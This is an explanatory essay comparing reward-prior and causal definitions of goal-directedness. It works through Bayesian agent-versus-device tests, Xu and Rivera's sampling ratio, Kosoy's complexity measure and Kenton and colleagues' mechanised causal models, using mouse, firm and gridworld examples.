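# Causal and reward-prior definitions of goal-directedness compared

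## What does it mean to define a system by its goals?

A system is goal-directed if it acts in order to bring about some outcome. A formal definition has to separate systems that aim at an outcome from systems that merely happen to produce it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a rock and a firm that both produce optimal outcomes, though only the firm seems to aim at its outcome. The rock is exactly the right size to block a certain pipe, so no other rock would be better at cutting the flow of water. The firm sets the price of its product at the level that brings in the most profit.

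There are two families of definitions of goal-directedness. On the reward-prior account, a system is goal-directed if the pursuit of some goal explains its observed behaviour better than a plain input-output rule does. On the causal account, a system is goal-directed if it would behave differently when its actions had different consequences. Much of the work comes from AI safety. As Xu and Rivera point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), an AI system can pursue a goal its makers did not intend only if it behaves in a goal-directed way. But the question of what makes a system goal-directed is older than AI safety, and it applies to mice and thermostats as much as to software.

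### The intentional stance

Both families come from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered a person playing chess against a computer, who has to predict the machine's next move. Taking what Dennett called the physical stance, the player would use the laws of physics to trace the input through the circuits, which is possible in principle but impractical. Taking the design stance, the player would follow the program step by step, assuming that nothing breaks. Even this was impractical for the best chess programs of the time, and the player did better to work out the most rational move, given the rules and aims of chess, and expect the computer to make it. This is the intentional stance, in which the observer ascribes beliefs and goals to a system because doing so predicts its behaviour. People constantly do this with animals. They don't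 need a theory of mouse brains to predict that a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go towards the cheese.

In 1971 Dennett held that a thing counts as an intentional system only relative to the strategy of someone trying to predict it. Dennett (1981) went further in *True Believers*, arguing that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and extensively is fully a believer, and that there is nothing more to being one. Anyone is free to adopt the strategy or not, but how well it predicts is an objective fact.

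*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two formal hypotheses about a system. An "agent" is a system described by the function it optimises, and a "device" is a system described directly by its input-output rule. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newtonian physics gives its parabolic path and "it wants to reach the ground" does not. The policy network of the Go-playing program AlphaGo is better described as an agent. Its device description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal of what it does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description "heat when it is too cold" and the agent description "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

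Kenton and colleagues start from a different phrase of Dennett's, that agents are systems whose outputs are "moved by reasons". Such an agent acts because it expects the action to lead to something it wants, so it would act differently if it knew that the action led elsewhere. They present their definition as either an alternative to the intentional stance or an elaboration of it, depending on how one reads Dennett. Dennett gives some support to the second reading. He observes that one can detach a simple thermostat from its boiler and make it regulate a water tank or the speed of a train without changing anything inside it, whereas a system with richer senses and more things to do would detect the change of surroundings and move into a new state that works there. But he treats this as a feature of the more impressive intentional systems. His test for whether something is an intentional system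 at all is still predictive success, and the reward-prior account follows that test more literally than Kenton and colleagues do.

### Policies and rewards

Making either idea precise requires a way to describe what a system does and what goals it might have. The usual choice is the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from reward). It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for each state and action, and a probability distribution over starting states. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

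A policy is a rule for acting: for each state, it specifies which action the system takes, or with what probability it takes each one. A reward function assigns numbers to states or to moves between them, saying how good each is. (Many authors say "utility function" instead; the difference does not matter here.) To score a policy, one adds up the rewards it collects, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. In the notation of Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, the value of a policy $\pi$ is

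$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over what may happen when the system follows $\pi$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 three steps ahead counts for 0.729 now. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy has a higher value.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a mouse in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse sees where the cheese is, then moves left or right. With two possible cheese locations and two actions, there are four deterministic policies: always go left, always go right, go towards the cheese, and go away from it. If the reward is 1 for getting the cheese and 0 otherwise, their expected rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 0, so going towards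 the cheese is optimal.

### The triviality problem

Every policy is optimal for some reward function, so being optimal for one is not enough to show that a system has a goal.

Every policy is optimal for some reward function. For example, if every step gives a reward of 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, every policy has a value of 10, so every policy is optimal. Excluding constant rewards doesn't solve the problem, because a reward can also be fitted to the policy's own actions. Skalse and colleagues prove this in one line. For any policy in any Markov decision process, they set the reward to 0 for every action the policy sometimes takes in a given state and −1 for every action it never takes there. No policy can score above 0, because no reward is positive, and the chosen policy scores exactly 0. If the chosen policy is deterministic, it is the only one that scores 0 from every state.

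Nor does the reward have to look contrived. In the mouse's world each of the four policies is the single best one for a reward that somebody could plausibly have:

| Policy | Chance of getting the cheese | A reward for which it is the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.5 | 1 for ending on the left square |
| Always right | 0.5 | 1 for ending on the right square |
| Towards the cheese | 1 | 1 for getting the cheese |
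| Away from the cheese | 0 | 1 for missing the cheese |

Dennett had discussed the same difficulty using the example of a lectern. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern with that belief and desire would keep still, which is what the lectern does. Dennett answered that this description gives us no predictive power we lacked before, because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and tailored its beliefs and desires to fit. This diagnosis seems right, but it is not yet a definition because it gives no way to measure tailoring.

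The problem also arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover a reward function from behaviour assumed to be optimal. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) first characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The Gradient's introductory article *Learning from humans* explains that these always include the reward that is zero everywhere, so Ng and Russell added a criterion for choosing among them. Such a criterion helps identify which goal a system has. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the extent to which a system has a goal at all is a separate question, and a criterion for picking the best-fitting reward will return a reward even for an object such as a rock.

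They also describe a partial remedy, which is to restrict what the reward may depend on, in particular by leaving out the system's own actions. How much this helps depends on the restriction. None of the rewards in the table depends on an action, yet together they still cover every policy. But if the reward may depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, then always going left is optimal only for a constant reward, so the definition starts to exclude some policies.

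### Weighing rewards by a prior

The reward-prior account deals with triviality by treating "this system has a goal" as a hypothesis that has to compete with another one. The tool is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence has come in. Let $G$ be the hypothesis that the mouse pursues some goal, $N$ the hypothesis that it does not, and $B$ the policy we observe. Then

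$$P(G \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid G)\,P(G)}{P(B \mid G)\,P(G) + P(B \mid N)\,P(N)}.$$

$P(G)$ is the prior, the probability of $G$ before anyone has seen the behaviour. $P(B \mid G)$ is the probability of the behaviour if $G$ is true. The ratio of $P(B \mid G)$ to $P(B \mid N)$ determines how much the behaviour shifts the odds between $G$ and $N$.

For $N$, suppose that a mouse without a goal follows one of the four policies at random, each with probability 0.25. For $G$, we need a second prior, over reward functions. We draw a reward from this prior, and the mouse follows a policy that is optimal for that reward. If the prior contains only the constant reward, the mouse is indifferent, and each policy again has probability 0.25 (if the mouse breaks ties at random). If the prior gives equal weight to the four rewards in the table, each policy also has probability 0.25. In both cases some reward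 trivially explains whatever the mouse does, but the behaviour is equally likely under $G$ and $N$, so it is no evidence of a goal.

The result changes if the prior favours some rewards over others. Mice are known to like cheese, so we might put half the weight on the cheese reward and spread the other half evenly over all four rewards. Going towards the cheese then has probability 0.625 under $G$, and if $G$ and $N$ started out equally likely, the probability that the mouse has a goal rises to about 0.71. For a mouse that runs away from the cheese, it falls to a third. Putting the extra weight on the reward for missing the cheese would swap these two results, so the conclusion depends on the choice of prior. A common choice is to favour rewards with short descriptions. In a large environment, a reward that lists the approved action for every state takes about as long to write down as the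 policy itself, so such a prior gives it very little weight.

Versions of the account differ in the prior and in what they use for $N$. Xu and Rivera use a policy picked uniformly at random, much as here, and imagine a coin flip to decide between the two sources. Orseau and colleagues also start from even odds, but their alternative is a collection of devices. This is harder to beat because a simple reflex can explain regular behaviour that a random policy cannot.

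### Changing how the world works

The causal account leaves the set of possible rewards alone and changes the evidence. Its basic tool is the causal graph, a diagram in which each node is a variable and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The mouse's world has three variables: the side the cheese is on ($S$), the direction the mouse takes ($D$) and whether it gets the cheese ($T$). Arrows run from $S$ to $D$, because the mouse can see the cheese, and from both $S$ and $D$ to $T$. The probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor per variable, each depending only on the variables with arrows into it:

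$$P(S, D, T) = P(S)\,P(D \mid S)\,P(T \mid S, D).$$

An intervention sets a variable from outside. In Judea Pearl's standard notation, $do(D = \text{right})$ means that someone makes the mouse go right, whatever it would have done otherwise. To compute the effect, we delete the factor for $D$ and keep the rest. Setting a variable can give a very different result from observing the same value. If the mouse always heads for the cheese and we see it go right, we can infer that the cheese is on the right, so the mouse gets it with probability 1. If we put the mouse on the right-hand square ourselves, its position carries no information about the cheese, and the probability is only 0.5. Interventions are also used to find the arrows. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues explain in *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022) that we can test for an arrow from A to B by changing A, holding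 everything else fixed and checking whether B responds.

However, setting a single value is not enough to show whether a system has a goal. Suppose customers buy $100 - p$ units of the firm's product at price $p$, and production costs nothing. Profit is $p(100 - p)$, which peaks at a price of 50. If a regulator imposes a price of 40 for one day, sales rise to 60, and we learn something about the customers but nothing about how the firm chooses its prices. Now suppose instead that the customers permanently become more price-sensitive and buy $100 - 2p$ units. At the old price of 50, the firm sells nothing. A firm that is trying to make money and learns of the change will move to 25, where profit is now highest, whereas the rock does not change size when the pipe gets wider.

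The causal account is concerned with changes of this second kind. They are lasting changes to how a variable depends on its causes, and the system has a chance to learn about them. Kenton and colleagues represent each such dependence with its own variable in the graph, called a mechanism variable. Their definition of an agent depends on whether the system's policy responds when other mechanisms change.

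This kind of experiment can also distinguish between rewards that fit the original behaviour equally well. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese, and someone rigs the floor so that a step to the left carries it right and a step to the right carries it left. The mouse gets plenty of trials to learn this. If it was after the cheese, its best policy is now the reverse of the old one. If it had the tailor-made reward, which penalises every step it did not use to take, its best policy is unchanged. A constant reward predicts neither outcome. If the mouse reverses its steps, we can rule out the tailor-made reward, which we could not have done by watching it on the old floor, however long we watched. If it keeps to its old steps, it may be acting out of habit or it may care about the steps themselves, and this experiment alone does not settle which.

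## How does a prior over reward functions turn behaviour into a measure of goal-directedness?

To apply Bayes' rule to a recorded run of behaviour, an observer needs to know how probable the run is if the system is a device and how probable it is if the system is an agent. Many devices and many goals are possible, so Orseau and colleagues compute each probability as a weighted average over the candidates.

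### Averaging over devices and over goals

Suppose the observer watches a system for $T$ steps. Write $x$ for the sequence of inputs it receives and $y$ for the sequence of outputs it produces. A device $d$ is a rule that gives a probability to each possible output, given everything that has happened so far. Every device has a prior weight $w_d$, and the weights sum to 1. If the system is a device, the run has probability

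$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_{d} w_d\, d(y \mid x).$$

The agent side works the same way, with a weight $w_u$ for each reward function $u$:

$$M_g(y \mid x) = \sum_{u} w_u\, \pi_u(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_u(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a system pursuing $u$ would have behaved like this. To find it, the observer first works out which actions are optimal for $u$ at each step. A perfect agent would take only those actions, but then a single slip would rule out the goal for good. Orseau and colleagues therefore let their agents make mistakes. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the agent picks one of the best actions, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one of the others. The observer doesn't know $\varepsilon$ and averages over all values from 0 to 1. If there are four actions and exactly one of them is best at every step, a run with $m$ mistakes has probability

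$$\pi_u(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{T+1}\binom{T}{m}^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^{m}.$$

Ten steps without a mistake have probability 1/11, and ten steps with one mistake have probability 1/330. A system moving at random would produce any particular ten-step run with a probability of about one in a million, so the run with one mistake is still strong evidence for the goal.

With even prior odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

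$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_d(y \mid x) + M_g(y \mid x)}.$$

### Six runs in a gridworld

This was tested on a simulated triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent hypothesis gives equal weight to four goals, one for each balloon. A device's response depends only on what is in the cell in front of it (a wall, nothing, or a balloon of one of the four colours) and on its last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible responses to each, so there are more than $10^{14}$ deterministic devices. The average also covers devices that respond with some randomness.

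Under this average, each of the four moves has probability 1/4 the first time the system meets a situation. If the system has met the situation $n$ times before and always made the same move, that move now has probability $(n+1)/(n+4)$. The device hypothesis therefore assigns the behaviour a high probability when the system meets few distinct situations and responds to each one consistently.

The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation. The difference between the two columns is the logarithm of the odds.

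| Run | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

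Pure guessing gives a loss (negative log-probability) of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, per step. For the circling run, guessing gives a total loss of 34.7, which is lower than the loss under the four balloon goals, so those goals explain the run worse than guessing does. The device hypothesis gives a loss of about 18.1 by the rule above, roughly half that of guessing, because a tight circle in open space involves just four situations, each of which comes up about six times. For the straight run, the difference of 6.85 amounts to odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of an agent. The agent hypothesis has to treat much of the slow route to a balloon as mistakes, which adds a lot to its loss, but the route is hard to find and a simple reflex explains it even less well.

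Someone watching the wall-following run might be tempted to call it an agent that wants to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues reply that "when there is a wall in front, turn right" describes the same behaviour simply and without any goal. This is a fair point about simplicity, but the experiment doesn't test it, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals. (The paper's posterior for this run also doesn't match its own likelihoods, which imply log odds of 25.46 where the paper lists 17.24. The verdict is the same either way.)

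The method classifies the random run as a device with probability 0.92, which is misleading. Guessing would give a negative log-likelihood of 138.6, so neither hypothesis captures any pattern in the run. The best-fitting agent makes the wrong move about 60% of the time. The device hypothesis comes out ahead only because it fits slightly less badly. Since the two probabilities must add up to 1, one hypothesis can get a high probability even when both fit badly. Anyone using the method should therefore look at the likelihoods as well as the posterior.

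For the run with two goals, Orseau and colleagues changed the agent hypothesis's prior so that the agent may switch goals, with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$, because people often change their minds halfway. For an agent that never switches, this adds at most $\ln(t+1)$ to the log loss. Without this change, the agent hypothesis has a log loss of 92.14 on the run, which is then classified as coming from a device, at odds of about a trillion to one.

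The experimenters chose the triangle's moves themselves and didn't compare the results with human judgements, so the six runs illustrate how the method behaves but only weakly test whether it detects goals.

### Sampling rewards at random

Xu and Rivera score a whole policy instead of a run, so their measure needs the system's response in every state. They compare three ways of generating a deterministic policy:

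- Uniform policy sampling picks an action at random in each state.
- Uniform reward sampling draws an independent reward between −1 and 1 for every transition from one state to another, then takes an optimal policy for those rewards.
- Uniform sparse sampling does the same but gives rewards to only a few randomly chosen transitions, and leaves the rest at zero.

Sparse rewards stand in for simple ones, because it takes fewer numbers to specify them. To measure goal-directedness, one picks two of these methods and divides the probability of the policy under the more goal-directed method by its probability under the other. For example,

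$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{uniform reward sampling})}{P(\pi \mid \text{uniform policy sampling})}.$$

$G$ can take any value from 0 upwards, and 1 is neutral. Real systems are rarely optimal for anything, so Xu and Rivera also describe a version that samples policies whose expected reward is close to the best.

One can compute $G$ by hand in a small enough world. For example, suppose a system can go left to A or right to B, and at B it chooses between C and D. The run ends at A, C or D. The rewards for these three states are independent draws from the same uniform distribution, nothing else carries a reward, and there is no discounting. A policy includes a choice at B even if the system never gets there, so there are four policies, and uniform policy sampling gives each one probability 1/4.

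Each of A, C and D has the highest reward with probability 1/3. If C is best, the optimal policy goes right and chooses C, and likewise for D. If A is best, the optimal policy goes left, and its choice at B is equally likely to be C or D. So the two policies that go right each have probability 1/3, and the two that go left each have probability 1/6. Dividing by 1/4 gives a $G$ of 4/3 for going right and 2/3 for going left. (Sparse sampling gives the same numbers here if ties break at random, because it also treats the three end states alike.)

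A system that goes left may pursue A as persistently as another system pursues C, but it gets a lower score because fewer of the possible rewards make going left the best choice. $G$ therefore measures how much of the reward prior a policy satisfies rather than how persistently the system pursues one goal. Xu and Rivera intend this, since they think a goal-directed policy should be good for many rewards. That requirement seems reasonable for a general-purpose planner, but it lowers the score of a system with a single unusual goal.

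### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

In larger worlds there are too many reward functions to go through, and a tiny change in one reward can change which policies are optimal. Xu and Rivera get around this with their coin flip, which decides between reward sampling (heads) and policy sampling (tails). Let $p$ be the probability that a given policy $\pi$ came from heads. By Bayes' rule,

$$p = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{reward sampling})}{P(\pi \mid \text{reward sampling}) + P(\pi \mid \text{policy sampling})}.$$

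The expression for $1-p$ has the same denominator, with $P(\pi \mid \text{policy sampling})$ on top. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = G(\pi).$$

So a classifier that learns to guess the coin from the policy also estimates $G$. In the fork, $p$ is 4/7 for a policy that goes right, and 4/7 divided by 3/7 is 4/3, as before. If the coin is too easy to guess, $p$ is very close to 0 or 1 and the ratio $p/(1-p)$ becomes unreliable. In that case, Xu and Rivera suggest estimating it in stages, by multiplying the ratio of sparse to uniform reward sampling by the ratio of uniform reward sampling to policy sampling.

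They tested the method on 10,000 randomly generated decision processes with 10 states, 4 actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every action had a deterministic outcome, and every state had at least one action that led back to it (a self-loop). They gave random rewards to a random number of transitions, computed optimal policies for half of the processes, and used random policies for the other half. Then they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network to tell the two halves apart.

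Self-loops were the best predictor, followed by the number of states within one step of those the policy visits, and then by how long the policy takes to start repeating itself. Optimal policies had fewer self-loops and more onward connections. Combining the predictors raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network was not significantly better than the logistic regression.

Xu and Rivera expected this pattern because *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. A policy that stays in a self-loop has given up its options, and so has the system that goes left in the fork.

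The experiment shows that a classifier can tell the two sampling methods apart in these worlds. It does not establish that the difference is goal-directedness, because the labels came from the sampling methods and not from any independent judgement. A classifier that sees only the number of self-loops also gives the same score to every policy with that number, so it estimates an average over those policies rather than $G$ for each one. Xu and Rivera's features and classifiers were not good enough to tell sparse from uniform reward sampling.

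$G$ also depends on the structure of the world. Xu and Rivera computed optimal policies for 10,000 random reward functions in less structured processes, with random transition probabilities. The most common policy came up only one to three times. If these processes also had 10 states and 4 actions, there were about a million possible policies, and a policy with a $G$ of 1,000 would have come up about ten times. Smaller differences could have gone unnoticed, but there was no sign that any policy was optimal much more often than the others. In such a world, $G$ is probably close to 1 for most policies, whatever the system's goal.

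### Charging for complexity

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, compares the complexity of a policy with the complexity of the goal that explains it. The complexity $K$ of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. To explain a policy $\pi$ one may choose any computable reward function $U$, along with a universal computer $M$, which fixes the system's prior beliefs about its environment. The score is

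$$g(\pi) = \sup_{U, M}\left(\min_{\pi'} K(\pi') - K(U, M)\right),$$

where the minimum covers every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well as $\pi$ by the standard of $U$ and $M$. The first term is high if no simple policy would do the job as well. The second is the price of the explanation.

Suppose a reward function and a set of beliefs take 100 bits to describe together, and the shortest policy that does as well as $\pi$ takes 900 bits. Then $\pi$ scores at least 800. A reward for doing exactly what $\pi$ does would not raise the score, because it takes about as many bits to describe as $\pi$ itself, so the difference is about zero.

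A policy $\pi$ can never score much more than its own complexity, because $\pi$ itself always counts among the policies that do at least as well as $\pi$. So a rock, or a system that always takes the same action, gets a low score. A long table of random responses should also score low, since any reward that singles it out takes about as long to describe as the table itself. However, Kosoy only conjectures that random policies generally have low scores. Kosoy suggests reading $g$ as the number of bits of a policy that contribute to its agency. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that considers every computable environment, has an infinite score.

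Kosoy offers this measure as a reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, who argued that behaviour alone is not enough to infer a system's reward function. If a policy scores highly, the rewards that give it that score are natural candidates for its goal, though they are not unique. Kosoy had conjectured that even a perfect agent's reward is essentially unique, but conceded that this version was false after a reader asked about changes to the reward in situations the agent never enters. For example, setting the reward to zero after an action the agent doesn't take leaves its policy optimal.

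Another reader of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raised the more serious objection that strong optimisers can be short programs. A general planning algorithm takes a fixed number of bits. A program that combines this algorithm with a reward function and an instruction to search for an enormous length of time could be a powerful agent but only slightly longer than its reward function, so it would score low. Kosoy agreed that this is an important point, and regards the definition as a toy model that should be replaced by one that also counts computing time.

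The definition is also hard to apply because $K$ is uncomputable in general and changing the reference computer shifts the score by a constant. In a world as small as the fork, where two bits can specify any policy, that constant affects the score more than anything else.

### How the verdict depends on the observer's assumptions

All of these measures depend on choices that the observer makes before seeing the behaviour. The table below shows how much those choices matter in the fork. It starts with the values of $G$ from above and changes one assumption at a time. At B, C is on the left and D on the right.

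| Policy | Original | A more likely to be best | Reflexes more likely | Left and right swapped on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then C | 4/3 | 2/3 | 8/3 | 2/3 |
| Right, then D | 4/3 | 2/3 | 8/9 | 2/3 |
| Left (would choose C at B) | 2/3 | 4/3 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| Left (would choose D at B) | 2/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |

The second column of numbers uses an equal mixture of the original reward prior and a prior under which A is always best, and this change alone reverses every conclusion.

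Shuffling which state gets which rewards, in every possible way, turns any prior over rewards into a set of priors. Turner and colleagues prove that, when agents maximise long-run average reward, at least as many of these priors favour the branch with more places to end up as favour the other branch. For example, a prior that puts all the reward on A sends every agent left, but moving the reward to C or to D sends every agent right. In a sense, then, going right is the more common choice across priors. This may not rescue the original result, because an observer has one particular prior and, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, some of the shuffled versions may be much more likely than others.

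The gridworld verdicts also depend on the reward prior. Suppose the observer had allowed for 4,000 equally likely goals instead of four, and none of the new ones fitted the straight run. The run's negative log probability under the agent hypothesis would rise by $\ln 1000$, from 11.31 to 18.22, and the device hypothesis would narrowly win. Now suppose the observer instead added a fifth goal that rewards every step around the loop that the circling triangle follows. With equal weights, the negative log probability of the circling would be about 4.9 under the agent hypothesis and 18.01 under the device hypothesis, so the triangle would count as an agent. The prior could prevent this only by giving the circling reward a weight of less than about one in 2.5 million. A prior that halves the weight for every extra bit of description would do so if the reward took 22 bits or more to describe.

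More data can correct some of these effects. A low prior weight counts against a hypothesis only once, so a longer run towards a balloon would eventually outweigh it. But if the prior leaves out the right hypothesis altogether, as it did for the triangle that switched goals, a longer run may just make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. With $G$, more data can't reduce the prior's influence, because the measure already takes the whole policy as given. MacDermott and colleagues avoid weighing rewards against each other by scoring a system against one stated reward function at a time.

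The choice of devices matters just as much. The third column of numbers replaces the uniform baseline with one that favours simple reflexes, giving half its weight to "always turn left" and "always turn right" and spreading the other half evenly over all four policies. Going right and then choosing D is now slightly better explained as a reflex. Xu and Rivera describe their uniform baseline as a rough approximation to the device average, which they call more elegant.

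If the observer includes every computable device and weights each by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits, the odds in favour of "agent" stay bounded however long the observer watches. This weighting is Solomonoff's prior, which learns to predict any computable behaviour. Some of the devices contain the short planning algorithm that caused trouble for Kosoy's measure. If the planner takes $c$ bits, any agent is also a device at most $c$ bits longer, so the odds can never rise above about $2^c$ to 1.

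Orseau and colleagues are aware of this and consider a prior that also penalises devices for computing time. But this prior doesn't penalise the agent hypothesis for the computing time that planning takes, so almost anything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest giving reward functions a weight of $2^{-2\ell}$ instead of $2^{-\ell}$. The factor of two is only an example, and other factors could lead to different verdicts.

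Finally, the observer needs a model of the environment to identify the optimal actions. In the last column of the fork table, the observer's map has left and right swapped, which reverses every verdict even though the system and the prior are unchanged. The same problem arises when the observer's map is correct and the system's is not. The triangle that took 66 steps to reach its balloon may have made no mistakes if it did not know about the shorter route. The general version of Orseau and colleagues' method allows for agents that are uncertain about their environment and learn about it as they act, though the gridworld version assumes that they know the map. Kosoy's measure lets the observer attribute unusual beliefs to a system, with a penalty measured in bits.

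$G$ also depends on how far ahead the system looks. Turner and colleagues point out that if only the next state's reward matters and every state's reward is drawn from the same distribution, each next state is equally likely to be the best one. In that case, if B had its own reward, drawn in the same way, every policy in the fork would have a $G$ of 1.

### Is agency relative to an observer?

Orseau and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled "A Relative Definition of Agency", hold that whether it makes sense to call something an agent depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently they can use each kind of description. An observer with enough computing power might predict a Go program's moves from its weights without needing to mention winning. Two observers can therefore disagree about whether the same system is an agent without either being wrong.

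Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that this gives up on objective measurement. On their view, a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has independently of the model. They also doubt that there is a right level of detail for describing goals. A tennis player may want to win the match, win it by a certain margin, or win it in under a certain number of minutes, and these goals are generally hard to tell apart.

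The second objection is less serious for the reward-prior account than it might seem. If several versions of a goal predict the same behaviour, their contributions to the agent hypothesis add up, so the observer can conclude that the system is an agent without knowing its exact goal. The level of detail still affects the prior weights, as the example with 4,000 goals shows.

The first objection seems correct but limited, because a measure can be relative to an observer without being arbitrary. Once the observer has fixed the two sets of hypotheses, their weights and a model of the environment, the posterior can be calculated. Observers can also compare their predictions. The observer who allowed for a change of goal gave the goal-switching run a probability about $7 \times 10^{14}$ times higher than the observer who did not. That is a good reason to prefer the assumptions that allow for a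 change of goal, and it fits Dennett's later view that the success of the intentional strategy is an objective fact.

Comparing predictions won't settle every disagreement, though. The device and agent descriptions of a thermostat, for example, predict the same behaviour in an ordinary room, so an observer who starts out favouring one has no reason to switch, however long they watch.

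## How does the causal account define an agent?

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. They proposed this causal definition in 2022, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in 2023. The definition relies on predictions about what a system would do if its surroundings changed. Two descriptions of a system can imply different behavior after such a change even if they imply the same behavior in its usual surroundings.

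Making the definition precise requires a model in which an experimenter can change how the world responds to the system's actions and then check whether the policy changes too. It also requires a way to tell whether the policy changed because of its consequences or for an unrelated reason.

### Mechanisms as variables

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse tries to go left or right ($D$), ends up on one of the outer squares ($X$), and either gets some cheese or doesn't ($U$). The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability $p$ and slips to the other side with probability $1-p$. The cheese is on the right with probability $q$ and on the left otherwise. Unlike the mouse in the earlier examples, this one can't see the cheese before it chooses.

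An ordinary causal graph of this world has an arrow from $D$ to $X$ and another from $X$ to $U$. The numbers $p$ and $q$ and the mouse's policy affect the probabilities, but they don't appear in the graph. Kenton and colleagues add them. In their mechanised structural causal model, every object-level variable has exactly one mechanism variable, marked with a tilde, which sets how it depends on its object-level causes. (A structural causal model is a causal graph with an equation for each variable, giving its value in terms of its direct causes and random noise.) For the mouse,

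$$P(D, X, U \mid \tilde{D}, \tilde{X}, \tilde{U}) = P(D \mid \tilde{D})\,P(X \mid D, \tilde{X})\,P(U \mid X, \tilde{U}).$$

The value of $\tilde{X}$ is $p$, the value of $\tilde{U}$ is $q$, and the value of $\tilde{D}$ is the mouse's policy, which here is the probability that it tries to go right.

The model may also contain arrows from one mechanism to another, and the definition of an agent depends on these. They conflict with the common assumption that changing one mechanism in a causal model leaves the others unchanged. That assumption is reasonable for physical laws. For example, some countries are more mountainous than others, but altitude affects air temperature in the same way in all of them. The assumption fails for the price-setting firm, whose pricing rule changes with its customers.

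Putting mechanisms into the graph is an older idea. *What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid, 2024) surveys an approach Dawid has worked on since 2002, in which a variable $A$ can have an extra node that shows whether $A$ is developing naturally or someone has forced it to a certain value. Kenton and colleagues point out that Dawid's 2002 paper also had a graph with a parameter variable for each ordinary variable, much like their own. Dawid acknowledged that the parameters might be linked but did not pursue that possibility.

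In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) drew arrows from the parameters of a game to the players' decision rules, and from one player's rule to another's. These arrows can form a loop, because each player's best rule may depend on the other's. Their model specifies in advance which variables are decisions and which are payoffs. Kenton and colleagues use a version without these labels and try to recover them from experiments.

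### Changes before and after the policy is set

An example from Hammond and colleagues shows why the timing of a change matters. A firm decides whether to hire an applicant whose temperament it can't observe. It gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. Suppose the firm can learn nothing about temperament from the application, and a share $h$ of applicants are hard workers. Hiring is worth $3h - 2(1-h)$ on average and rejecting is worth $-h$, so the firm should hire whenever $h$ is above one third.

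With $h$ at 0.5, the firm hires. If $h$ falls to 0.2 and the firm learns of this before it settles on a rule, it stops hiring and loses 0.2 per applicant. If $h$ falls after the firm has committed to its rule, it keeps hiring and loses 1 per applicant. Hammond and colleagues call the first kind of change a pre-policy intervention and the second a post-policy intervention. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) retains this distinction and shows how to break any causal intervention in a game into a set of primitive ones.

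In a mechanised model, a pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism, and a post-policy intervention changes an object-level variable. Kenton and colleagues illustrate the difference by putting the mouse on the ice repeatedly and assuming that it can adapt its policy only from earlier episodes.

Suppose the mouse habitually tries to go right, with $q$ at 0.9. If someone picks it up in a single episode and puts it on the left-hand square, that is an object-level intervention. The mouse's chance of cheese in that episode is only 0.1, but its policy hasn't changed, because it had no warning. If someone instead moves most of the cheese to the left in every episode from now on, that is a mechanism intervention. The mouse will often find nothing on the right, and it can learn from this.

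To find out which policy the mouse ends up with, an experimenter has to wait until it stops learning and then watch it for many more episodes (strictly, infinitely many). People can adapt much faster because an experimenter can tell them what has changed.

### The mouse on the ice

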